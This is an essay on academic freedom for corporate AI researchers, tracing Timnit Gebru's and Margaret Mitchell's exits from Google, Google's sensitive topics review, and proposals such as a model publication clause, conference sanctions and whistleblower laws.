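# Academic freedom for researchers in corporate AI labs after Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

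## The dispute at Google and what academic freedom means in a company

Academic freedom is a researcher's freedom to choose questions and publish results without punishment by the employer. Universities support it with tenure and professional norms. Companies offer their researchers no tenure, and in older industries outsiders take this into account. Independent experts are wary, for example, of pollution studies paid for by a mining or chemical company. But much of the research on the harms of artificial intelligence comes from inside the companies that build the technology, as Simonite (2021) pointed out in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. The freedom of company researchers therefore affects what the public learns about AI.

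That freedom became the subject of public dispute on 2 December 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Google. Gebru, a computer scientist, had shown with Joy Buolamwini in 2018 that commercial software for detecting gender in photographs was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. At Google, she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. She left after managers ordered her to withdraw a paper on large language models, which learn to predict language from huge quantities of text and can therefore produce it. Within days, employees and outside scholars petitioned Google to commit to academic freedom.

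### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), argues that the environmental harm from ever larger models falls on people who gain little from them, and that the training text is too vast to document and overrepresents dominant and prejudiced views. It adds that the models string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", while readers take the fluent result for the words of someone accountable. The paper is a survey with no new experiments, but its subject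 mattered to Google commercially because one such model, BERT, already helped to run the company's search engine.

Google's managers knew about the project early. Jeff Dean, the head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's downsides. When she told him about the draft in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also alerted the communications department. According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, the paper went into internal review on 7 October and was approved a day later. The authors submitted it to a computer science conference.

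About six weeks after that approval, on the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several of her team members by 27 November. Kacholia also gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the unnamed critics proposed no specific edits. They objected that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they said Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems it described.

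Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper. On Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that either the paper had been withdrawn or the names had been removed from it. Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday, 1 December. In one, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later work. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to settle her team. She sent the other email to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, her team's lab. In it, she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices and advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "it doesn't make a difference".

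The next evening one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Kacholia had written that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Kacholia's stated reason for the hurry was that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

### Resignation or dismissal

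Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff. Platformer printed it in full, beside Gebru's message to the list, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that it went to the conference before reviewers had responded. A team from several departments then judged it below the company's standard. Dean wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", namely newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had made demands, including the identity of every person consulted, and had said she would leave if Google refused them. Google, by his account, accepted her resignation.

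Gebru denied that she had resigned. "I had asked for simple conditions first", she tweeted, according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, and she had expected to discuss them after her holiday. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) reports that she told Kacholia that, without more discussion, she would *plan* to resign after a transition period. Her notice was therefore conditional, and Google dropped the condition and picked the date. Vice reported that under California law, a worker who gives notice of a departure date and is then removed at once by the employer counts as fired. That fits Gebru's case fairly well but not exactly, since she had proposed to negotiate a date rather than naming one.

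Google employees gave evidence against both of Dean's criticisms of the paper. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group, published figures on past internal reviews showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. So the two-week rule existed, but reviewers often did not enforce it. On the missing research, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review". A reporter who obtained the draft for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references and found that the draft did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, while arguing that this work had not gone far enough. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. Google may still have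 meant its objections, since a company can enforce a rule on a paper it worries about even if it lets the rule slide elsewhere. But authors normally fix a thin bibliography by adding references, and it is hard to see how that complaint alone would lead to an order to withdraw the paper.

Gebru and Google agree on much of what happened. Dean himself wrote that the paper had approval when the authors submitted it. Both sides say the company then asked her to withdraw it, as Kahn (2020) noted in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Nobody disputes that she set conditions, that Google refused them, or that Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. Simonite could not establish who decided against the paper or why, and both remain unknown. Google told him that managers had held back details of the feedback partly because they feared Gebru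 would spread it around the company. Some people suspected that the aim was to protect a profitable technology, while others suspected a turf war with rival ethics teams that were closer to the product groups.

### What the sensitive topics review added

Google required every paper to pass an internal publication review before it was submitted or released outside the company. Employees said this review was traditionally meant to catch things like trade secrets. In 2020 Google added a further check for certain subjects, called the sensitive topics review, which three employees said began in June. Reuters revealed it that December in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

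Google used internal web pages to ask researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any subject on a list. The list included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, sentiment analysis, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also had dozens of other subjects, among them the oil industry, China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, religion, insurance, location data, self-driving vehicles, and systems that recommend or personalise web content. Google's stated reason was that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

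Reuters found at least three papers in which Google officials had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks videos on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding "the real challenges". The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization. In the published version the authors wrote that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and all references to Google products had gone. So had the credit to Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.
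- In a paper on AI for understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after a request from reviewers, according to one source.
- A third group had found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the authors cut a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law. The finding itself stayed in.

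Google published all three, so the reviewers affected only wording and emphasis. Dean said that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. Three known cases are few by comparison, though Reuters could count only what insiders were willing to show it. Mitchell, who was still at Google when she spoke to Reuters, said that blocking work for reasons unrelated to "high-quality peer review" would be censorship.

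Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive topics review, and Dean attributed the decision to the regular process, so her case is not a clear example of this policy.

### The missing names and Mitchell's dismissal

The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major (Bender's student) and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation reads "The Aether". Bender and colleagues state in the acknowledgments that seven people wrote it and that some were required by their employer to remove their names. In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) names them as Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Google's order did not stop the paper, but it took three researchers' names off their own work and left Mitchell listed under a joke pseudonym.

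By the time of publication Mitchell had also lost her job. She had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and had written a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google's security software flagged the activity, and the company suspended her access in January. It dismissed her on 19 February 2021, the same day its leaders promised changes after an inquiry into Gebru's exit. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Kahn reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) that the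 Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had expressed concern about retaliation when Google first suspended her. Both explanations can be true, because an employer may pursue a real breach of policy harder when the employee is a critic.

### A professor and an employee

The usual American definition of academic freedom comes from the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed on with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", provided they perform their other duties. It also counts researchers at academic institutions as teachers, even if they do not teach. Research done for money should be based on an understanding with the university's authorities. When professors speak as citizens, the university should not censor or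 discipline them, but they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they do not speak for the institution.

Tenure protects academic freedom in universities. After a probation of at most seven years, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause, except at retirement or in a financial emergency. If the facts are in dispute, the professor should receive written charges, a hearing with an adviser present, and a full record of the hearing. If the charge is incompetence, other scholars should testify. Gebru, by contrast, heard an anonymous critique read aloud and lost her job by email.

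Most company researchers in the United States work under at-will employment, which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, without showing cause or giving them a hearing. They also commonly sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them from disclosing the company's non-public information. This weakens their position because they would need reviewers' comments, drafts and internal emails to show that a company suppressed a paper for bad reasons, and such agreements cover that kind of material.

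"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had coauthors at both Google and the University of Washington. Bender, who had tenure at the university, gave the draft to a reporter and defended it on the record. She asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google coauthors, for fear of repercussions, and said the affair was "underscoring the value of academic freedom". Gebru was less inclined to treat universities as a model. In an interview with the same magazine, she argued that academia and industry share the same racist and sexist habits and many of the same people.

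The 1940 principles are also hard to apply to a company. The AAUP bases them on the premise that universities exist for the common good and not to further the interest of the institution. A business exists largely to further its own interest, so anyone who wants academic freedom inside one needs another argument for it.

### Choosing, publishing and criticising

The later debate often treats academic freedom in a company as a single thing, when the events at Google involved three separate freedoms.

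Gebru had considerable freedom to choose her question. Dean encouraged the topic and nobody stopped the work. The sensitive topics review is more relevant to this freedom than her own case is, because it required consultation before a project began. A researcher who foresees months of correspondence with lawyers may pick an easier subject, in which case there is no blocked paper to protest.

Kacholia's order took away the freedom to publish a result. Company researchers can have that freedom without a written promise, as Gebru did at Microsoft. In 2018, while she worked there, she and Buolamwini published findings on face analysis that faulted Microsoft's product, among others. According to Simonite, a product manager questioned her about the study but nothing more came of it, and the lab promoted the press coverage on its homepage. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from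 the business, but only by custom, which managers could abandon at any time.

Freedom to criticise an employer covers hiring, the treatment of staff and the review process itself, as well as research. Professors have some protection under the AAUP's later interpretation, which says that an opinion expressed as a citizen is not grounds for dismissal unless it clearly demonstrates unfitness for the post. Google could reply that it expected Gebru, as a manager, to represent the company, and that she had urged hundreds of colleagues to abandon its diversity work. Kacholia cited Gebru's message to them as the reason for ending her employment early. Google's official reason for dismissing Mitchell was breaches of security. A company that had promised its researchers only the freedom to publish could have given both reasons without breaking that promise.

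## The case for written guarantees of freedom to publish

Advocates of academic freedom at Google argued that the public depends on companies for much of what it knows about AI products, and that company research is of little use to readers if the companies can remove unfavorable findings. They proposed a publication guarantee, a written promise in a contract or company policy that limits an employer's power to block or alter its researchers' work.

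### Why one withdrawn paper affects the others

Companies produce a large share of AI research. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) counted papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, the field's main annual meeting, splitting credit for each paper among its authors. Google ranked first with 167 papers, and Stanford University was second with 82. The study also found a growing net flow of researchers from universities into companies, which hold data and computing power that outsiders cannot easily get. Outside scholars are therefore often poorly placed to check what a company's researchers report.

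A company that removes findings it dislikes also damages the credibility of the papers it leaves alone. A reader of a reassuring Google paper cannot tell whether the researchers found nothing worrying or a manager cut what they found. An outside critic quoted in The Swaddle's *Open Letters by Tech Industry, Google Employees Criticize Google's Lack of Transparency* could no longer be confident that a paper's recommendations had not been "carefully pruned by someone at Google". Brown's *Ex-Google researcher* reports a 2021 talk in which Gebru made the same argument. She said that once companies censor research, the papers that come out "end up being more like propaganda", and that the researchers who last in such a company may be the ones who never touch anything it finds important. If she is right, managers need to block very few papers, because other researchers learn from those cases what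 to avoid.

A guarantee could also benefit the company that gives it. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that the chance to publish helps companies attract researchers who want academic standing. Readers are also more likely to trust a company's favorable findings if they can see that it lets its researchers publish unfavorable ones.

This argument supports a narrower freedom than professors have. It is strong for findings about the risks of products that people use, but weak for, say, a cheaper way to cool a data centre, since a company that keeps that secret misleads nobody. Some people draw a different conclusion from the same worry. Jurowetzki and colleagues want stronger public research. Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team at Google, and Dylan Baker later argued for organisations free from corporate profit motives in *AI Ethics Are in Danger. Funding Independent Research Could Help*. Gebru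 herself was developing an independent institute by the time of her talk. But independent researchers would still lack much of the companies' internal data, so guarantees for the people inside would remain useful.

### Promises from Google

The day after Gebru's exit, Google Walkout for Real Change published a petition called "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru". Within days, about 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 other supporters had signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). The campaign group No Tech For Tyrants gives the final counts as 2,695 employees and 4,302 others in *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, a student pledge not to work for Google until it met the petition's demands.

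The signatories wanted something in writing because, they said in a passage quoted by DIGIT, Gebru's firing had overthrown "a working understanding of what kind of research Google will permit". Researchers had relied on a custom that managers dropped without notice.

They made three demands:

- Dean, Kacholia and the others involved should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they came to reject the paper.
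- Google should explain the decision to the public, including its users and academic colleagues.
- Google Research should make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", strengthen its published Research Philosophy, and give clear guidelines on how it reviews research.

Only the last of these would protect a future paper, and it is vague. The signatories did not say which objections a reviewer may raise, who hears an appeal, or what happens if Google breaks its commitment.

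Gebru's own team was more specific in a letter that Hanna sent on its behalf to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on 16 December 2020. Much of the letter concerned personnel. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that the team wanted Kacholia's removal from its reporting line, apologies from her and Dean, and an offer for Gebru to return at a higher level. The researchers also wrote that their work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

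Two of their other demands come close to the terms of a guarantee. They asked Google to promise not to harm workers who had spoken up for Gebru, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands*. They also wanted a public statement guaranteeing research integrity even in areas tied to the company's business, such as large language models. VentureBeat, which obtained a copy of the demands, reported that the team gave Google until the end of March 2021 to clarify its sensitive topics review.

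Both documents ask for a public commitment and better policy, which Google would write, interpret and enforce itself, and neither asks for a term in anyone's employment contract. The one precedent is mixed. Eidelson and Bergen noted that after a mass walkout in 2018, Google stopped forcing employees to take workplace claims to private arbitration but left most of the organisers' demands unmet. An "unequivocal commitment" is much harder to check than the removal of an arbitration rule, so the team's dated and specific requests look more useful than the petition's broad one.

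### Rules agreed before the research starts

In *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Google Brain cofounder Andrew Ng wrote that he had submitted papers for company review, set review policies for others, and pulled papers he coauthored when he thought them below standard. He wanted the AI community to agree on a common set of rules. He conceded that one set might not suit every company, but thought shared expectations could nudge companies towards balanced policies.

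Ng called some company interests "completely legitimate", such as keeping certain inventions secret and patenting them. He was less definite about inconvenient truths, saying only that researchers and companies differ in how willing they are to point them out. He left open whether a company should answer for the quality of research published under its name or leave that to peer review. He also noted that many companies can in practice stop a paper when it suits them.

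Ng's one firm conclusion was that both sides should set expectations ahead of time "and then abide by them consistently", so that nobody spends months on a paper before learning that it can't be published. Google was inconsistent when it held Gebru to a two-week rule that its reviewers often did not enforce. But a company could meet Ng's condition by telling new researchers that it will block any unflattering paper, and then always doing so. Protection for researchers would have to come from the content of the rules, which Ng invited readers to suggest. Those rules would become contractual only if companies wrote them into employment agreements, which Ng did not ask them to do.

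*Truth and Responsibility in Research*, a University of San Francisco proposal by Razvan Amironesei, Fernando Diaz, Rachel Thomas and Andrew Smart, two of them at Google, outlines a one-day online workshop at NeurIPS for about twenty academics and company researchers, with a white paper to follow. Participants would identify the explicit and unspoken limits on what industry researchers may publish, and consider whether readers should judge industry research differently.

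The proposers also asked how anyone should identify harm to a company's reputation. Even at universities, academic freedom makes some allowance for the employer's reputation, since the AAUP asks professors for restraint because the public may judge their institution by what they say. The question is hard for a publication guarantee because a paper that exposes a flaw in a product nearly always harms the company's reputation, and a guarantee with an exception for such harm would protect very little.

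### Sanctions from conferences and reviewers

Company researchers need outsiders to accept their papers, which gives the research community some power over their employers. Conferences rely on volunteers to review submissions, and VentureBeat reported in December 2020 that, within a week of Gebru's exit, several academics had begun refusing to review papers from Google until it changed its position.

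Google Walkout for Real Change took up the idea in March 2021, after Google had dismissed Mitchell as well. Its December petition had been addressed to Google and had left enforcement to the company. Now its organisers wrote that Google was "not committed to making itself better" and turned to people outside. According to Inside Higher Ed, they asked conferences to require companies to submit their publication approval policies along with their papers, to refuse to review papers that lawyers or similar company representatives had edited, and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliate against researchers. They also asked universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted "externally enforced and validated standards of research integrity".

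In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, Kirkham (2022), a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, suggested that companies that do not respect academic freedom should lose the right to submit papers and to have their researchers on programme committees, which choose what a conference accepts. He argued that peer reviewers should decide whether a paper is good enough, and that Google took over that job when it ordered the withdrawal of a paper on supposed grounds of quality. He also thought it fair to expect companies to follow the academic community's ground rules, since they gain a great deal from it, including expert review of their work and access to its graduates. The ACM and the IEEE, the main professional bodies in computing, could support this by telling members how to deal with companies that break those rules. As of 2022, he wrote, there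 was no publicised case of either body acting to enforce academic freedom.

Kirkham also made a gentler proposal, suggesting that conferences could set up a separate track for papers that uncover wrongdoing or expensive flaws. Its reviewers would be paid, work faster and take special care over conflicts of interest. He observed that researchers who write such papers may in effect be whistleblowers, yet the usual process forces them to publish under their own names.

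A ban would affect researchers as well as their managers. If conferences had barred Google in December 2020, they would have excluded Gebru's former team, including three people whose names Google had just removed from the paper. The rule against lawyers' edits has a similar flaw. VentureBeat reported that a coauthor of another paper on language models called changes by Google's legal department "deeply insidious", and under that rule a conference would have refused that coauthor's paper. Asking companies to disclose their approval policies would do less harm. Inside Higher Ed compared such disclosure to a conflict-of-interest policy, and it would at least tell readers who had the power to change the text.

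In early March 2021 the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where the disputed paper was about to appear, suspended Google as a sponsor. Michael Ekstrand, its sponsorship co-chair, said in a statement to VentureBeat (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*) that keeping Google for 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". The conference still let Google's researchers attend and present, and it kept DeepMind, an AI lab with the same parent company, as a sponsor. Ekstrand said in Times Higher Education (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*) that Google would be "on equal footing with any other organisation" the following year.

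Google lost very little from the suspension. The most expensive package in ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* cost $75,000 and bought a large logo, a spoken acknowledgment, eight free registrations and access to a list of willing attendees. Sponsors had no say over papers or speakers, so Google lost no influence over either. Few conferences had more reason to act than FAccT, since Gebru had co-founded it and Mitchell was a programme co-chair. It had also received money from large technology companies every year, according to research described in VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Organisers who depend on such sponsors may find it difficult to threaten them with anything stronger than a suspension.

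Seventeen specialists in AI ethics recommend in *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2021) that the community act collectively to support researchers, especially those from marginalised groups, who may face more barriers to speaking out. They also want the profession's accepted standards to develop further.

### Whistleblower law and a union

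The Walkout organisers also addressed their March letter to state and national lawmakers, asking them to strengthen whistleblower protection, meaning laws that bar retaliation against people who report specified wrongdoing or danger to specified recipients. They relied partly on Sonia Katyal, a Berkeley law professor who had studied existing whistleblower laws in the context of AI and called them "totally insufficient". Katyal feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. A week before the letter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also urged the US government to protect workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

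Brown reported that Gebru wanted three kinds of law: whistleblower protection, stronger labour law so that AI researchers could organise against things they see going wrong, and anti-discrimination law. She wanted the last because, she argued, people from marginalised groups are often the first to notice when a technology harms them and the most insistent about it, so a company that drives them out also loses their warnings.

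Legal protection has the advantage that a company cannot repeal it. But whistleblower laws protect reports of wrongdoing, and the paper that Google blocked surveyed the risks of a whole class of technology without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A researcher in Gebru's position would need a different kind of rule, one that protects publishing ordinary, legal, unwelcome findings.

A union could in principle obtain a written right to publish by negotiating a collective contract with an employer that formally recognises it. Google workers had spent a year preparing a union in secret, and they brought its launch forward after Gebru's exit, according to Michigan Public (2021). The Alphabet Workers Union went public on 4 January 2021 with about 225 members, far fewer than it needed for formal recognition (O'Brien, 2021, *Google workers form new labor union, a rarity in tech*). Membership passed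 900 within a month. It was a "non-contract" union by design, and Tech Brew (2021) reported that its founders mainly wanted to influence what Google builds. The union has since won a data centre worker her job back, according to CODE-CWA's *Alphabet Workers Announce Union*, so it can help individuals by campaigning, but it cannot add a right to publish to anyone's terms of employment without a collective contract.

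### A model clause applied to December 2020

None of the proposals is contractual. The petition and the team letter ask for company policy, Ng asks for shared norms, conferences can only impose sanctions from outside, and whistleblower protection depends on statute. The clause below, which does not come from any company or campaign, illustrates what a contractual guarantee might look like.

1. The company has 14 days after receiving a paper to object in writing.
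2. It may object only to protect confidential information, personal privacy or a patent.
3. It leaves the paper's quality to peer review.
4. Either side may appeal to a panel with at least one member from outside the company.
5. The company may not retaliate against a researcher for using these rights.

These grounds are close to what some Google researchers thought already applied. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told Dean in a tweet quoted by Inside Higher Ed that Google employees had often described the review to her as mainly an intellectual property check. She asked, "If Timnit's paper was weak, why not trust academic review?"

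Gebru's paper entered Google's internal review on 7 October 2020, so under the clause's 14-day limit the company would have had until 21 October to object. The clause would have given Google the two weeks that Dean wanted, whatever the conference's timetable, and the argument over who broke which rule would have mattered much less. Kacholia gave her order on 19 November, four weeks after that deadline, but Google would probably have read the paper more carefully in October if it had known it had only 14 days.

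In a letter that VentureBeat quoted in December 2020, the Walkout group said the authors received no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. Under the clause, a spoken objection like the one Gebru heard would have had no effect. Google would have had to send the authors its criticisms in writing, and they could have answered them point by point.

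A term limiting the grounds for objection would have made the biggest difference. Google's known objections all concerned the paper's quality or tone, so Google could not have relied on them even if it had raised them on the first day of review. The conference's reviewers, who accepted the paper, would have judged it instead. The order to remove authors' names would have failed for the same reason, and the paper would have come out with all seven listed.

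Google might instead have looked for a ground that the clause permits. The managers' criticisms touched on how the company had engineered its own language models, and a lawyer might have called some sentence on that subject confidential. On appeal, the panel would have asked which sentence was secret and whether the authors could cut it. A survey of published work contains few secrets, so the likely result would have been a small edit rather than withdrawal. The appeal would also have given Gebru much of what she asked for in her email of 1 December. The clause does not require the company to name its reviewers, but she would have had less reason to issue an ultimatum if she had a written objection and a panel to hear her.

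The clause would have helped least against retaliation. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had sped up her exit because of her message to colleagues. Gebru could have argued that this was a pretext and that the real cause was the paper. The panel would then have had to determine the managers' motives, largely from emails and documents held by the company. Her message was also partly about Google's diversity programmes, which the clause does not mention.

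## The case that such guarantees cannot be enforced

A written guarantee is not useful if a company that wants to stop a paper can easily get round it, and there are good reasons to think it could. Managers can cite an acceptable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, and they control hiring and budgets long before anyone writes a paper. Courts are slow. Some people deny that a business owes its researchers this freedom.

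### Pretext

Meredith Whittaker helped organise the 2018 walkout at Google and later became faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. After Gebru's exit she told Vice that companies "can spike any research they want" and retaliate against people whose conclusions they find inconvenient. She favoured research integrity standards at Google and across the industry, but did not think they would be enough.

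The model clause rules out both reasons Google gave in 2020. A company could still cite confidentiality, which is the hardest reason for outsiders to check because they would have to see the confidential information.

But a pretext can sometimes be detected, because a company that invents a reason to stop one paper may have ignored the same reason elsewhere. A lawsuit against Google by Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager in its research division, contains a possible example. His job included judging whether Google could sell a machine-learning method for arranging the components of a computer chip. Google had described the results as "superhuman or comparable" to existing designs. Chatterjee's (2023) *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* alleges that his team's tests did not support this claim. In a March 2021 comparison, a much older method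 called simulated annealing did about as well on most parts of the chip, did better on the crowded ones, and reached its best result faster.

According to the complaint, Google sent a paper praising the new method to the journal Nature in November 2020 without internal publication review. That same month, Kacholia ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper that had passed that review. Dean, who defended the order by citing the two-week rule, was an author of the Nature paper. Google later refused to publish a rebuttal by Chatterjee, three colleagues and several outside scientists. The company told The New York Times in 2022 that the rebuttal did not meet its standards and that it stood by the original paper. If Chatterjee is right about the review, Google exempted a favorable paper from the process it enforced against a critical one.

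American courts use comparisons of this kind in discrimination cases, where a worker can challenge the employer's stated reason by showing that it did not apply the same rule to similar colleagues. The records needed for such comparisons are hard to get. The public knows how often Google's reviewers did not enforce the deadline only because employees published the figures. The panel in the model clause would need the company's log of review decisions to see whether the company tends to claim confidentiality mainly for papers with unfavorable findings, but the clause as drafted does not give the panel that log. Without it, the objection largely succeeds on confidentiality.

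### Control before there is a paper

A company can keep research from starting, and so never need to block a paper, because it decides whom to hire, which teams get money and computing power, and who gets promoted. Hanna and Whittaker (2020) argued in the Wired opinion piece *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* that corporate-funded research "can never be divorced from the realities of power", however sincere the company's promises may seem.

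*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' funding of research with that of the tobacco industry, which used this kind of control extensively. In 1986 the tobacco companies' research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. A right to publish would have changed very little, because the studies the industry would have wanted to suppress did not exist. Abdalla and Abdalla see a parallel in how Google cites the number of papers it has released on responsible AI. They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, which they say they cannot prove,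 but they think the money distorts it anyway.

Managers can also punish researchers for findings before they become a manuscript. In November 2020 Chatterjee sent senior managers a memo that questioned the chip team's claims. The following April, by his account, Google gave him a written warning for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional tone, lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year. The model clause would not have covered the warning, because it concerned what he had told colleagues. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who worked on the comparison with simulated annealing, had his name removed from the internal report at his manager's request. He later wrote that he feared retaliation because the results had implications for the Nature paper, which his manager had co-written.

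These examples show that a right to publish is not enough, but it may still be worth having. Tenure is valuable even though universities do not promise professors a budget either. Companies also start research that may turn out badly for them, as Google did with Gebru's. A guarantee would protect researchers when a company starts a project and then dislikes the result.

A company that knew it could not block a bad result might, however, decide not to commission the study, which would be a real loss. Companies would still have to look for dangers in the products they plan to sell, if only to avoid lawsuits, so they would probably cut back most on broad surveys like Gebru's, which no product team needs. The model clause does not prevent this, and it is hard to see how any rule about publication could.

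### Money instead of a paper

Even a researcher who can prove pretext may get little from it. A court might award money years later, when the research is out of date and the team has scattered.

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, after he had said he would take his concerns to the chief executive and the board. He sued that May, and his amended complaint accuses Google of wrongful termination and of breaking California's whistleblower law. Google argued that the case was an internal matter, only "a disagreement between scientists" over chip design. In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused to throw out the two claims, saying that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of suspected unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had already won dismissal of other claims. Sixteen months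 after Chatterjee lost his job, the two sides were still arguing over whether the case could proceed, and the rebuttal had become public only because someone leaked a draft.

Winning the lawsuit would not have got the rebuttal published either. In a footnote, Chatterjee says he does not count Google's refusal to publish his team's findings as an "adverse employment action", the kind of harm on which a retaliation claim depends. Damages may also be a weak deterrent. He alleges Google was discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with a company that the chip claims might have misled, and one manager's lost pay is small by comparison.

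A guarantee that existed only as company policy would be weaker still. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed an employer to end a job security policy that had no fixed term, as long as it had kept the policy for a reasonable time and gave reasonable notice. Google could presumably cancel a publication policy in much the same way. This is a good reason to put the promise in individual contracts, preferably with a clause that forbids the company to change it without the researcher's consent.

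The remedy problem matters less if researchers can publish without going to court. Under the model clause, the authors can submit once the deadline for objections has passed, and the panel could settle a dispute within weeks. An outside coauthor gives further protection, as Bender did for Gebru's paper. The time limit and the appeal therefore withstand this objection fairly well.

American courts rarely order an employer to take back a worker under an ordinary contract, so a ban on retaliation would have to give the panel hearing the dispute the power to order reinstatement. Arbitrators often have that power under union contracts. A reinstated researcher would still return to managers who had wanted them gone.

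### What whistleblower law covers

The main whistleblower laws and proposals protect different people for different kinds of report:

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Public authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues with power to investigate |
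| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, as introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the EU's AI Act applies to breaches of that Act | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws | Internal channels or public authorities; the public under certain conditions |
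| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health, safety or the environment | The employer or a designated regulator; others under stricter conditions |

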